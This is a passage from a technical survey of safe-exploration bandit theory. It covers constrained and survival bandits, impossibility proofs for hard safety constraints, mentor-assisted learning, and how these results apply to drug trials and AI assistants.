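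The algorithm can play harmful arms often even when the best mixture is a single permitted arm. Chen and colleagues simulated such a problem with four arms over 50,000 rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm and an older one that also works with mixtures each played the unsafe arm at least 8,000 times, while Chen and colleagues' own algorithm played it about 550 times. They explain that a learner choosing among mixtures must explore much more than one choosing among single arms because it has far more options to compare.

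### Optimism about both reward and risk

Chen and colleagues avoid mixtures and compare the learner with the best single arm whose average risk is within the limit. Write c(a) for the average risk of arm a and μ⋆ for the average reward of the best permitted arm. Their regret is the sum over all rounds of

max( μ⋆ − μ(aₜ), c(aₜ) − τ )

In the two-arm example, each play of the harmful arm has a reward advantage of 0.5 and an excess risk of 0.99. Each play therefore adds 0.99, the larger of −0.5 and 0.99, to the regret. A learner with low regret now has to give up the harmful arm, whereas in the knapsack model it had to keep playing it.

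The algorithm works as follows:

1. Play every arm once.
2. For each arm, compute a lower confidence bound on its risk and an upper confidence bound on its reward.
3. Set aside every arm whose lower risk bound is above the limit, since that arm is almost certainly harmful.
4. Play the remaining arm with the highest upper reward bound, then return to step 2.

For a harmful arm with a high reward, the leading term of the bound on its expected number of plays is ln T / KL(c, τ), where c is the arm's true average risk and τ is the limit on that risk. The KL divergence has the same role as in the Lai–Robbins bound, but it compares the risk with its limit instead of comparing two approval rates. If the risk is 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51, and at T = 1,000,000 the leading term is 13.8/0.51 ≈ 27 plays. About 13 or 14 of those plays do harm.

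| True risk | Limit | Harmful plays in a million rounds (leading term) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 1,130 |

In the two-arm example in the first row, the best plans under a total budget or an expected-cost limit used 10,000 plays. In the last row, an arm only slightly above the limit gets many more plays, because the learner needs more data to distinguish it from a permitted one.

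Real drugs can be like this last case. Chen and colleagues based a simulation on a published trial of an arthritis drug. The trial's infection rates for five doses, including a dose of zero, were between 16% and 29%. With the limit at 21%, they ran the simulation for 50,000 patients to see the learner choose the unsafe doses less often. They estimate that with a limit of 20%, the learner would need about 100,000 patients to reduce the use of one dose, with an infection rate of 20.9%, to a third of patients. A dose-finding trial usually enrols hundreds of patients, so the logarithmic bound offers little practical protection when the excess risk is small, though a small excess also matters less.

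For severe harm, the greater obstacle is the opening step, in which the algorithm plays every arm once. If any arm is harmful, the learner is certain to break a hard constraint within the first K rounds. With 1,000 possible replies, 20 of which could lead to a death, it tries all 20. Removing this step would not help, because an arm without data has a lower risk bound of zero. The learner would treat that arm as permitted and favor it because its reward is uncertain.

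Replacing optimism about risk with pessimism would stop these trials, but it would also stop the learning. An untested arm has an upper risk bound of 1, so the learner could never play that arm alone and would never get the data to lower the bound. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this by mixing the untested arm with a safe one, but this mixing causes the harmful plays. Algorithms that constrain every action need another source of evidence, such as a known similarity between arms.

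### Where an average is enough

The four models can be compared on one problem. Suppose again that users prefer the harmful style, that it injures one in 1,000 of them, and that the careful style, which is the default, injures nobody. A developer sets the limit at one injury per 10,000 users and runs the learner for a million users:

| Model | Uses of the harmful style | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
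| Conservative bandit | nearly 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Knapsack, best plan | about 100,000 | about 100 |
| Limit on expected cost, best mixture | 100,000 | 100 |
| Doubly optimistic, leading term | 9,800 | 10 |

The conservative bandit does worst because its constraint does not cover injuries. It was designed to protect a company's revenue, and a running total is enough for that. A running total is also enough for other applications that Elumar and colleagues describe, such as a factory that must not sell more goods than it has in stock, or a satellite that must not use more energy than its solar panels have supplied. The physical limit in both cases is on the running total, so a single large withdrawal does no damage if the reserve can cover it.

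Side effects are different because each one happens to a particular person. Chen and colleagues' regret formula is still reasonable for mild side effects, since a small excess of risk adds little to it. They also discuss constraints on more than one kind of risk, so a trial could track nausea and infections separately.

Limiting the average is the wrong approach for deaths and permanent injuries, because later successes with other users cannot undo them. The developer's limit allows exactly the 100 injuries in the table. A stricter limit would reduce that number, but not to zero while the learner still has to discover the harm by trial. If the limit on expected cost is zero, a mixture may contain only arms that never do harm. The safe start then has no slack, so the bound of order √(KT)/(τ − c₀) becomes infinite.

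## Proofs for constraints on every action

A learner can keep to a limit in every round and still improve if it can use its results with safe arms to learn about arms it has not tried. Most proofs of this kind assume that an arm's harm is a weighted sum of its features, such as the amount of each drug in a mixture, and that the same unknown weights apply to every arm. The learner can then use small doses to estimate how harmful larger ones would be. It tries an arm only when its data already show that the arm is safe, so it can identify harmful arms without trying them.

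### How a safe set grows

Suppose each arm is a dose x of a drug, which causes an average harm of f·x, with a limit of 1. Before the trial, the doctors know only that f is at most 4. Doses up to 0.25 are the safe start, because they cause an average harm of at most 1 even if f = 4. The true value of f is 2, so doses up to 0.5 are also safe, but the learner doesn't know this.

The learner gives 64 patients a dose of 0.25 and measures the harm to each. Suppose the readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing a reading by the dose gives an estimate of f, but dividing by 0.25 also multiplies the noise by four. The average of 64 such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. If that average is 2 and the learner allows two standard errors on either side, f lies between 1.5 and 2.5. (A real proof uses wider intervals, which hold in all rounds at once.) Doses up to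 1/2.5 = 0.4 are now safe whatever the value of f within this interval. Readings at 0.4 are more informative, since the learner divides the noise by a larger number. If the estimate stays at 2, the trial might continue like this:

| Readings so far | f lies between | Doses safe for every such f | Doses safe for at least one such f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 4 | up to 0.25 | any |
| 64 at dose 0.25 | 1.5 and 2.5 | up to 0.40 | up to 0.67 |
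| 100 more at dose 0.40 | 1.78 and 2.22 | up to 0.45 | up to 0.56 |
| 1,000 more at dose 0.45 | 1.93 and 2.07 | up to 0.48 | up to 0.52 |

The third column gives the *pessimistic set*, which contains an arm only if every value of f consistent with the data makes it safe. The fourth gives the *optimistic set*, which contains an arm if at least one such value makes it safe. As long as f lies in its interval, a learner that stays inside the pessimistic set never breaks the limit.

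This caution reduces the total benefit only slightly. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the dose. After t readings near the best dose, the interval for f extends about 2/√t on either side, and the highest dose the learner can give falls short of 0.5 by about 0.5/√t. Over T rounds, these shortfalls add up to about √T. For a million patients, that is about 1,000 units of dose out of an ideal total of 500,000.

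When arms have several features, the learner repeats four steps:

1. Find all the weights that are consistent with the results so far.
2. Keep only the arms that are safe under all of these weights.
3. Among them, play the arm whose reward might be highest.
4. Record the results, which rule out more weights, and return to step 1.

The learner also has to vary its safe choices. If the arms are mixtures of two drugs, a learner that gives only the first drug gets no information about the second.

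### Safe-LUCB

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proves regret bounds for Safe-LUCB, an algorithm of this kind. One application is a power grid whose operator influences customers' demand and must never overload the network. In the paper's model, the same unknown weights determine an arm's reward and its harm. The learner observes only the reward, but it knows the formula that connects the two and uses it to infer the harm.

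Safe-LUCB begins with a pure exploration phase, playing random arms from the safe start, and then switches to the four steps above. The best permitted arm may lie outside the pessimistic set at first, which causes extra regret that Amani and colleagues call the "regret of safety". If the best arm's harm is below the limit by a known margin, on the order of log T exploratory rounds are enough to bring that arm into the set. The total regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, as it would be without the constraint. Halving the margin makes the exploration phase about four times as long.

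But the best arm often has no margin. In the dose example, the best arm is 0.5, exactly on the limit, and no finite amount of data can bring it into the pessimistic set. The proof for this case uses only the data from the exploration phase. After n exploratory rounds, the learner may fall short of the best arm by about 1/√n in each later round, so its regret is of order n + T/√n. Choosing n of order T^(2/3) minimizes this sum and gives regret of the same order. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. The same bound applies if there is a margin but the learner doesn't know it. A heuristic version that estimates the margin as it explores did better in simulations.

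### Blending and scaling arms

Later algorithms reached √T without a long separate exploration phase, usually in models where the learner observes the constrained quantity directly. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires the expected reward to stay above a floor in every round, whereas conservative bandits constrain only the running total. The learner knows a baseline arm and blends it with a random one. The blend is itself an arm, unlike the mixtures in the previous section, which pick one of several arms by chance. For example, a patient would receive 78% of the standard combination of drugs and 22% of a random combination.

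The safe share of the random arm depends on how far the reward may drop. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the baseline had an expected reward of 2.24 and the floor was 20% lower, which allowed a share of 22.4%. A floor 10% below the baseline would have halved that share. When the learner has enough data in all directions, it plays the arm that looks best if that arm's lower confidence bound is above the floor. Khezeli and Bitar proved a regret bound of order √T log T. In 250 simulated runs, their algorithm's expected reward never fell below the floor, while that of Kazerouni and colleagues' conservative algorithm did early on. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm had higher regret at first.

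In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019), Moradipari, Amani and colleagues also obtained regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. They found that the randomness of Thompson sampling helps enlarge the safe set.

Another approach is to choose an arm optimistically and then scale it down until it is certainly safe. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) uses the optimistic set to choose a direction, such as the proportions of the drugs in a mixture, and the pessimistic set to choose the total amount. If one direction is clearly better than all the others, the learner picks a wrong direction only on the order of log² T times. After that, it only has to find the right amount.

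In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) turned the scaling step into a general method. An ordinary learning algorithm, which ignores safety, proposes an arm from the optimistic set. Their algorithm then multiplies it by the largest factor, at most 1, that brings it into the pessimistic set. In the dose example, when f lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the ordinary algorithm might propose 0.67, and a factor of 0.6 reduces the dose to 0.4.

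The reduction lowers the reward, but the learner gets information in return. At a dose of 0.4, the harm could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, a range of 0.4. The learner also cut the dose by a share of 0.4. In this example, that share can never exceed the range of possible harm at the dose given, so a large cut always comes with a large uncertainty, which each reading reduces. Similarly, UCB keeps its regret low because it loses a lot only on arms it knows little about.

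For linear constraints, this gives a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work on the same problem. The rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. But the learner must find out after each round what every arm would have earned, and an assistant that sees only the reaction to its own reply doesn't have that information. Sridharan and Yoo leave bandit feedback to future work.

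The regret bound also depends on the reward and slack of the safe start. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) prove a bound of order d√T multiplied by 1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where d is the number of features, r₀ is the reward of the safe start and τ − c₀ is its slack. With a reward of 0.5, the multiplier is 3.5 if the slack is 0.2 and 26 if the slack is 0.02.

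### Limiting the harm that actually occurs

Most of these proofs limit an arm's average harm, so a permitted dose can still injure individual patients. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) argue against pessimism because slightly exceeding an average limit adds little to the harm that patients suffer anyway. They also object that pessimistic methods need a sizeable region of arms known to be safe. Their algorithm is optimistic about both reward and harm, like their earlier one for separate arms. Its regret grows only like log² T, but its total excess harm can be of order √T. This may be acceptable for mild harms, such as a small fall in a liver-function score, one of their examples.

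Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm that actually occurs in a round instead. In their model, a higher dose increases both the average harm and its variability. A dose is permitted only if

strength × [average harm + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))] ≤ τ

Here the strength is the dose's known effect on a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm is the average for this patient at the full dose, and κ measures how much the harm varies. Suppose the average harm is 0.5, κ is 0.2 and the limit τ is 0.5. A limit on average harm would allow the full dose, but the harm might then exceed τ in about half the patients. With δ = 0.01, the new condition allows a strength of only 0.45.

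The learner can only estimate the average harm, so it uses the highest value consistent with the data. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a regret bound of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, relative to the best policy that obeys the same strict condition. In their experiments, the harm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that limits only expected harm. They also tested their algorithm's regret on data from ageing batteries, with the current as the dose and the temperature as the harm, but they have not yet tried it on patients.

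Here δ is the permitted chance of a violation in each round. With δ = 0.01, a run of 10,000 rounds could contain 100 violations. To keep the chance of any violation in the whole run at about 1%, δ would have to be one in a million, which would reduce the permitted strength in the example from 0.45 to 0.32.

### What δ permits

When δ covers a whole run, the number of failures the guarantee allows grows with the number of runs. If a company deploys 1,000 separate learners with δ = 0.05, up to 50 of them may break the limit on average. The company can correct for this by dividing δ by 1,000, and the confidence intervals widen only slowly as δ shrinks. A single assistant that pools what it learns from a million users makes one run, but if it learns separately from each user, it makes a million runs, and at the same δ up to 50,000 of them may break the limit on average.

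Khezeli and Bitar let the designer choose the permitted risk of a violation separately for each round. With a constant risk of 5%, a run of 10,000 rounds could contain 500 violations. In their simulation, the permitted risk falls from about 6% in the first round to 0.0006% in the hundredth, so the risks of all rounds add up to no more than 10%.

A false assumption can make every learner fail at once. If the doctors believed f was at most 4 but it is actually 6, the opening dose of 0.25 causes an average harm of 1.5. All 1,000 learners then break the limit in the first round, whatever the value of δ.

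### Whether texts and tool calls meet the assumptions

The first obstacle for a system that writes replies or operates software is that it can't scale down most of its actions the way a doctor can lower a dose. Some tool calls do include a number, such as the size of a refund or the number of customers who receive an email. A developer could start with small refunds and let the learner raise the limit. But an assistant can't make deleting a file safer by deleting only part of it, and part of a medical answer may be more dangerous than the whole if it leaves out the warning.

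One way around this is to control how far the system's behaviour changes. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy, which could be an existing language model, and a new policy that may perform better. They cap how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. A strict cap almost reproduces the safe policy, while a loose one lets the new policy act freely. They set the cap by reweighting the safe policy's recorded results to estimate how much harm a less cautious policy would do.

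This method doesn't require a correct model of how actions cause harm, but the environment must stay the same. Actions that the safe policy never takes remain impossible. However, the guarantee limits only the expected loss, and a language model gives almost every text some small probability, so a harmful reply is usually still possible.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. In ordinary training with a safety constraint, the model may break the limit for a while before it settles down. Their algorithm keeps every version of the model it runs within the limit, with high probability, including the slightly altered versions it tries in order to work out how to improve. It adds a penalty that rises steeply as the model approaches the limit and takes steps too small to cross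 it. In tests that included a language-model task, the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training. A standard method crossed the limit repeatedly but came closer to the best possible reward.

The proof requires an impractical number of human judgements, which grows in proportion to ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, where ε is the permitted distance from the best model and d is the number of parameters. With only 100 parameters and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 10¹⁷, ignoring constant factors, and language models have billions of parameters. The limit again applies only to a model's average behaviour.

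Other work on language models also limits averages. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a series of word choices with an expected total cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains small models under a pessimistic cost limit, then runs a statistical safety test on each one.

Shared weights would help even without scaling, because the learner could judge a new reply by its resemblance to earlier ones. Language models can convert a text into a list of numbers, and Dragazis and Pacchiano used one to represent each battery's recent history as 2,048 numbers. A linear model could predict harm from such numbers. With d = 2,048, however, a regret bound of order d√T exceeds T until about four million rounds have passed, even without constants and logarithms, so it guarantees nothing useful about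 the reward before then.

Harm also probably doesn't depend on such features in a simple way. An extra zero can turn a correct dose into a fatal one while leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. If harm jumps at some point, a learner with a linear model gets no warning. Suppose the drug's harm at dose x is 2x up to a dose of 0.42 and far greater above it. The readings at 0.25 and 0.40 all fit the linear model, but the next step, to 0.45, does serious harm. Methods such as SafeOpt assume instead that harm changes smoothly, but a sudden jump would violate that assumption too.

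The learner also needs a measure of harm after each action. For tool calls, software can sometimes supply one by counting lost records or failed payments. For replies, developers usually have to train a second model to judge harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises an earlier model of this kind for reacting to alarming words, which led it to flag safe replies and pass harmful ones that avoided those words. The paper's proposed replacement agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. A bandit algorithm can average out random errors, but if the harm model consistently overlooks one kind of harm, more data will only make the learner more confident that such replies are safe.

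The safe start seems to be the easiest assumption to meet, since an assistant can refuse to answer or use only tools that read data without changing it. A refusal isn't always safe, though, for example when a user needs urgent medical help. The learner also has to learn something from its safe start. Sridharan and Yoo describe a learner whose only safe action is the dose zero. A zero dose causes no harm whatever the value of f, so the learner can repeat it forever without narrowing the range of f, and the pessimistic set never grows. Refusals similarly reveal nothing about how harmful an answer would be.

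A developer could start from a larger set of approved replies. If the replies can't be scaled, Sridharan and Yoo must also assume that any two possible theories about which replies are harmful make noticeably different predictions for at least one approved reply. The learner could then discover the harmful replies without sending one. This assumption fails for unrelated arms.

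## Proofs that safe learning is sometimes impossible

When arms are unrelated, no algorithm can meet a hard constraint on every action and also guarantee sublinear regret, because an arm that would seriously injure someone can look exactly like the best arm until the learner plays it.

### The two-world proof

Suppose an assistant has two arms. Arm A is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. Nobody has ever tried arm B, and there are two possibilities:

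- In the good world, B is safe and gives a reward of 1.
- In the bad world, B gives no reward and seriously harms the user.

The designers impose a hard constraint with failure probability δ. In the bad world, the chance that the learner plays B at any point in the run must therefore be at most δ. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. As long as the learner plays only A, it observes a reward of 0.5 in every round, whichever world it is in.
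2. Its decision to try B for the first time can depend only on these observations and on its own random choices, and neither differs between the worlds.
3. The chance that it ever plays B is therefore the same in both worlds, so it is at most δ in the good world too.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner in the good world plays A in all T rounds and loses 0.5 in each of them.

Its expected regret in the good world is therefore at least (1 − δ) · 0.5 · T. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is 4,950. A learner that never tried B would have a regret of 5,000, so allowing a 1% chance of harm in the bad world reduces expected regret in the good world by at most 50. If the designers wanted a regret of at most 100 in the good world, they would have to accept at least a 98% chance of harm in the bad world.

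Waiting doesn't help, because δ covers the whole run and more results from A provide no information about B. The proof also works if A's rewards are random, as long as they have the same distribution in both worlds.

The impossibility depends on bandit feedback. If the learner found out after each round what result B would have given, it could identify the world after one round without playing B. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* uses such full feedback to keep a learner's loss against a baseline almost constant. An assistant normally doesn't get this feedback.

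### Theorems about strategies and safe sets

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani et al., 2022) proves a similar result for decisions that form a tree, as in a card game where a player's moves alternate with chance events. Each round brings a reward and a cost, and the learner must keep its expected cost within a limit in every round, with high probability. In general, any algorithm that does this has regret proportional to T. Sublinear regret becomes possible if the learner knows a strategy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit.

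Regret is of order T if the known strategy lies exactly on the limit, but with slack λ, Bernasconi and colleagues obtained regret of order √T/λ. For a slack of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants. The negative result does not depend on the tree. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that it holds "even in simple stochastic multi-armed bandit instances".

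Slack helps in these papers because they limit the expected cost of a random choice between arms. In the two-world proof, by contrast, the learner can be stuck even when A is perfectly safe. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) call a limit on expected cost a hard constraint in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, but state in a footnote that a strategy satisfies it if its expected cost is within the limit.

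Suppose A costs 0, the harmful version of B costs 1, and the limit on expected cost per round is 0.1. The learner can then play B with probability 0.1 in every round. On average it plays A nine times before it tries B, so it loses only about 4.5 in the good world. In the bad world, it is almost certain to harm someone. Stradi and colleagues' safe algorithm works similarly. With these costs and one decision per round, it has a 10% chance of following an untested policy in the first round. If A's cost were exactly 0.1, any chance of playing the harmful B would break the limit, and the two-world proof would apply again.

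Sridharan and Yoo constrain the action itself, and their lower bound also covers arms that resemble each other. A learner gets stuck if it reaches a set of arms with three properties:

1. Every arm in the set is safe.
2. Even if the learner knew exactly how harmful each arm in the set is, any arm outside it might still be harmful.
3. The best arm in the set gives less reward than the best safe arm, by some amount c.

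Any learner that meets the constraint in every round, with high probability, then has regret of at least c · T. In the two-world example, the set contains only A, and c is 0.5. Sridharan and Yoo's theorem holds even if the learner knows how good the best safe arm is, because it still can't find that arm safely.

The same thing can happen on the bluntness dial, where the costs of two settings never differ by more than the distance between them. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the cost reaches it at setting 0.6. Between settings 0.6 and 0.8 the cost is above the limit, and at 0.9 it has fallen to 0.2. Even if the learner measures every setting up to 0.6 perfectly, it can't rule out a cost of 0.6 at setting 0.9, so it can never try the safe settings beyond the harmful ones. If 70% of users would approve of setting 0.9 and only 60% approve of the best setting below 0.6, the learner loses 100,000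 approvals over a million rounds.

Similarity between arms is therefore not always enough. In Sridharan and Yoo's example, a learner whose only safe dose is zero gets stuck, even though harm is a linear function of the dose and linear functions are easy to learn by ordinary standards.

Much of the difficulty disappears if only the total violation has to be small. The learner can then play whatever arm looks best among those that might be safe, without first reducing it to something certainly safe. Sridharan and Yoo prove that its regret is no higher than that of the ordinary learning algorithm it uses. For linear constraints with d features, the total violation is at most of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. In the two-world example, such a learner plays B in the first round and immediately discovers which world it is in:

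| Constraint over 10,000 rounds | Regret in the good world | Harmful plays in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful play, with 99% probability | at least 4,950 | at most a 1% chance of any |
| Expected cost of at most 0.1 per round | about 4.5 | 1 |
| Small total violation | 0 | 1 |

If B could do only mild harm, avoiding a regret of 4,950 is easily worth one bad reply. If B could kill someone, the developer has to choose the first row and accept the regret.

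### When losses can end the run

In the models so far, the run continues after a violation. In a *survival bandit*, the learner starts with a budget, each reward or loss changes it, and play stops for good when the budget runs out. In *Open Problem* (2019), Perotto and colleagues asked how to define regret for this model and what the best strategy would be. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama gave the first theoretical answers in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). One of their applications is a drug trial that stops if the patients' results become worse than a threshold that an ethics committee sets in advance.

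They proved that no learner can have sublinear regret on every problem of this kind. For any learner, there is a set of arms on which another learner would earn more by an amount proportional to T.

A small example shows why exploration becomes so harmful. Suppose the budget is 5, and each round adds or removes 1. The best arm wins 60% of the time. If the learner always plays it, the chance of eventual ruin is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13.2%. If the learner first plays a worse arm once, which wins only 40% of the time, and plays the best arm from then on, the chance of ruin rises to about 15.4%. Over a million rounds, a surviving learner can expect to earn 200,000, so this one exploratory play lowers expected earnings by about 4,400. Over ten million rounds, it lowers them by about 44,000. In an ordinary bandit problem, the loss would be 0.4 in both cases.

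Riou and colleagues therefore settle for a learner that no other can beat on some problems without doing worse on others, and they construct one for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Roughly, a good learner in this model plays apparently safe arms first and looks for more profitable ones when its budget has grown. The arm that is best for survival may not have the highest average reward. For example, an arm that wins 10% of the time, loses 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing earns only 0.09 per round on average, but a learner that starts with a budget of 5 and keeps playing it has a one in 100,000 chance of ruin.

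This strategy suits harms that accumulate, because a single round can remove at most 1 from the budget and the learner gets some warning before ruin. A larger budget from past successes would not make it safer to try an action that causes a catastrophe on its first use.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a broader result about agents whose actions have lasting consequences. If an agent is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment that a computer could simulate, then with probability 1 it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they count as being incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can't rule out that some untried course of action leads to a better future. For example, if it takes an action with a 1% chance of destroying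 it 500 times, its chance of survival is below 1%. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers almost perfect rewards forever, since an agent that received them could stop exploring.

The guarantee gives the agent no reason to avoid this outcome. It compares the agent only with the best that agent could still do from its present situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. The theorem doesn't apply if designers can rule out some environments in advance. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

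### What it costs to escape the proofs

Each of these results depends on assumptions, and a developer can avoid the result by changing one of them. For example, the two-world proof fails if the arms are similar, because results from A then contain information about B. But safety then depends on the similarity being real, and learning may be slow if the similarity is weak. In Sridharan and Yoo's method for arms that can't be scaled, part of the regret bound can grow in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference between what rival theories about harm predict for the approved arms.

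The similarity also has to last. An assistant's safe advice about a product may become dangerous when the manufacturer changes the ingredients. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that a learner can avoid all violations under changing constraints, but only if the change per round has a known limit. Without one, an abrupt change could make even an action that was safe in the previous round harmful before the learner could know. Their learner observes the whole constraint after each round and then keeps a margin equal to the largest possible change. If an action's constraint value can change by up to 0.01 per round, their regret bound is at least about 0.1 · T, ignoring constants. For regret to be sublinear, the changes must shrink as the horizon T grows.

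*Slack* allows some harmful plays, and it has to be large enough for learning to be possible. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that learning is impossible in the worst case if the slack is of order 1/√T, which is 0.001 for T = 1,000,000 rounds. At a slack of about 0.006, learning is possible, but the regret can be of order 30,000, compared with 1,000 without the constraint. Starting with a good safe strategy can reduce the regret that the constraint adds. In Genalti and colleagues' regret bound, the term due to the constraint depends on how much worse the safe strategy is than the best one, and it is ten times smaller if this difference is ten times smaller in every round.

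Researchers disagree about how often a suitable safe start exists. Stradi and colleagues consider the assumption mild because many real systems have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Riou and colleagues object that most of the applications they have in mind have no risk-free arm. Both can be right, since an assistant can usually decline to answer, but a patient who receives no treatment may get worse.

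A weaker constraint permits a limited amount of harm. If safe arms never cause harm, the learner can drop an arm as soon as it does, as *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) suggests, so each unsafe arm does harm only once. If safe arms also cause occasional harm, the learner needs a statistical test. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) presents one that eventually discards every unsafe arm, with a finite expected number of unsafe plays however long the run. The test also discards some safe arms, possibly including the best one.

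In one version of their problem, Stradi and colleagues assume that a strategy with slack exists but that the learner doesn't know what it is. Their algorithm first searches for such a strategy and may break the constraint while searching. The proof limits the search to a constant number of rounds that doesn't depend on T, but with a slack of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a single term of that constant is already about 45 billion rounds. The search may be much shorter in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

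Even a weaker constraint cannot always be met. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Mannor and colleagues that no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation sublinear when an adversary chooses both the rewards and the costs.

*Outside information* is the only one of these escapes that can work for unrelated arms without the learner playing a harmful arm. Someone might already know which world the assistant is in, perhaps because an earlier study tested B. But that knowledge has to be acquired somehow, and if it came from trying B on people, the harm merely happened earlier.

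### Systems that do not start from ignorance

A developer might object that every real system starts with more information than the learner in the two-world proof. Companies have simulators, written safety rules and records from earlier versions, and a language model has already learned a great deal from its training data. If this information makes the bad world very unlikely, giving up half the reward to guard against it seems unreasonable.

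The objection is correct about real systems, and it can justify trying B. If the developers have good reasons to put the probability of the bad world at 1%, the assistant can play B in the first round with a 99% chance of doing no harm. But that 99% depends entirely on the developers' estimate. If their reasons are bad and B is harmful, the assistant harms its first user, and its regret bound can still hold. The estimate also has to be much better if there are many such arms. A learner that tries 1,000 untested arms, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, will play about ten harmful ones.

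The prior knowledge must also be about B. If the company's records contain a billion replies in style A and none in style B, they are equivalent to a billion more rounds of A, and the two-world proof still applies. A simulator includes only the effects of B that its programmers put in, so it will omit any harm they didn't know about. If a written rule forbids B, the developers can treat B as a known harmful arm and delete it, but rules that don't cover B leave both worlds possible.

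Past trials of B are better evidence, but only about harms common enough to have shown up in them. If 3,000 people received replies in style B and none was injured, the developers can be 95% confident that the injury rate is below about one in 1,000. That still allows up to 1,000 injuries among a million users, and if B is popular, an algorithm with low regret will give it to nearly all users.

The safety claim in such cases rests on the trials, rules or similarity assumptions that cleared B for use. Even algorithms designed to be safe need such knowledge at the start. The learner in Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model has no data in the first round, so it relies on known limits on the patient's features and on their effect on harm. This prior knowledge determines which arms the learner may try, and a regret bound then limits how much reward it loses while finding the best of them.

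## Proofs that add a mentor or the option to abstain

If a learner could cause a catastrophe, its developers need a limit on the total risk over a run. A sublinear regret bound limits only the average risk per round. Suppose a learner runs for T = 1,000,000 rounds and has a 1/√T chance, or one in 1,000, of causing a catastrophe in each round. Its regret is sublinear because the average risk goes to zero as T grows. But over the million rounds it causes 1,000 catastrophes on average, assuming the first one doesn't end the run.

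The total risk goes to zero only if the risk per round shrinks faster than 1/T. At exactly 1/T, the learner causes one catastrophe on average, and its chance of causing none is about 37%, however long the run. At 1/T^1.5, the total risk over a million rounds is 0.001, and it is smaller for longer runs. Regret is *subconstant* if its total, and not just its average, goes to zero as T grows. T is the planned length of the run, so a learner with a longer run ahead of it can be more cautious from the first round. Its total risk can therefore end up lower, even though total risk can only rise during a run.

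### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues proved that a learner can sometimes achieve subconstant regret if it has a mentor. In each round, the learner receives an input, such as a patient's X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. A single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero, whereas it would reduce a sum over a million rounds by at most 1.

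The learner never observes these payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It gets all its information from the mentor's answers, so it can learn what to do without trying dangerous actions itself. The learner in the two-world proof could not do this.

To ask less often over time, the learner has to apply old advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the learner follows advice the mentor gave for a different input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar cancer risk, so advice about one should be nearly as good for the other. With L = 0.1 per millimetre, reusing the advice would raise the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.01.

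This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other.

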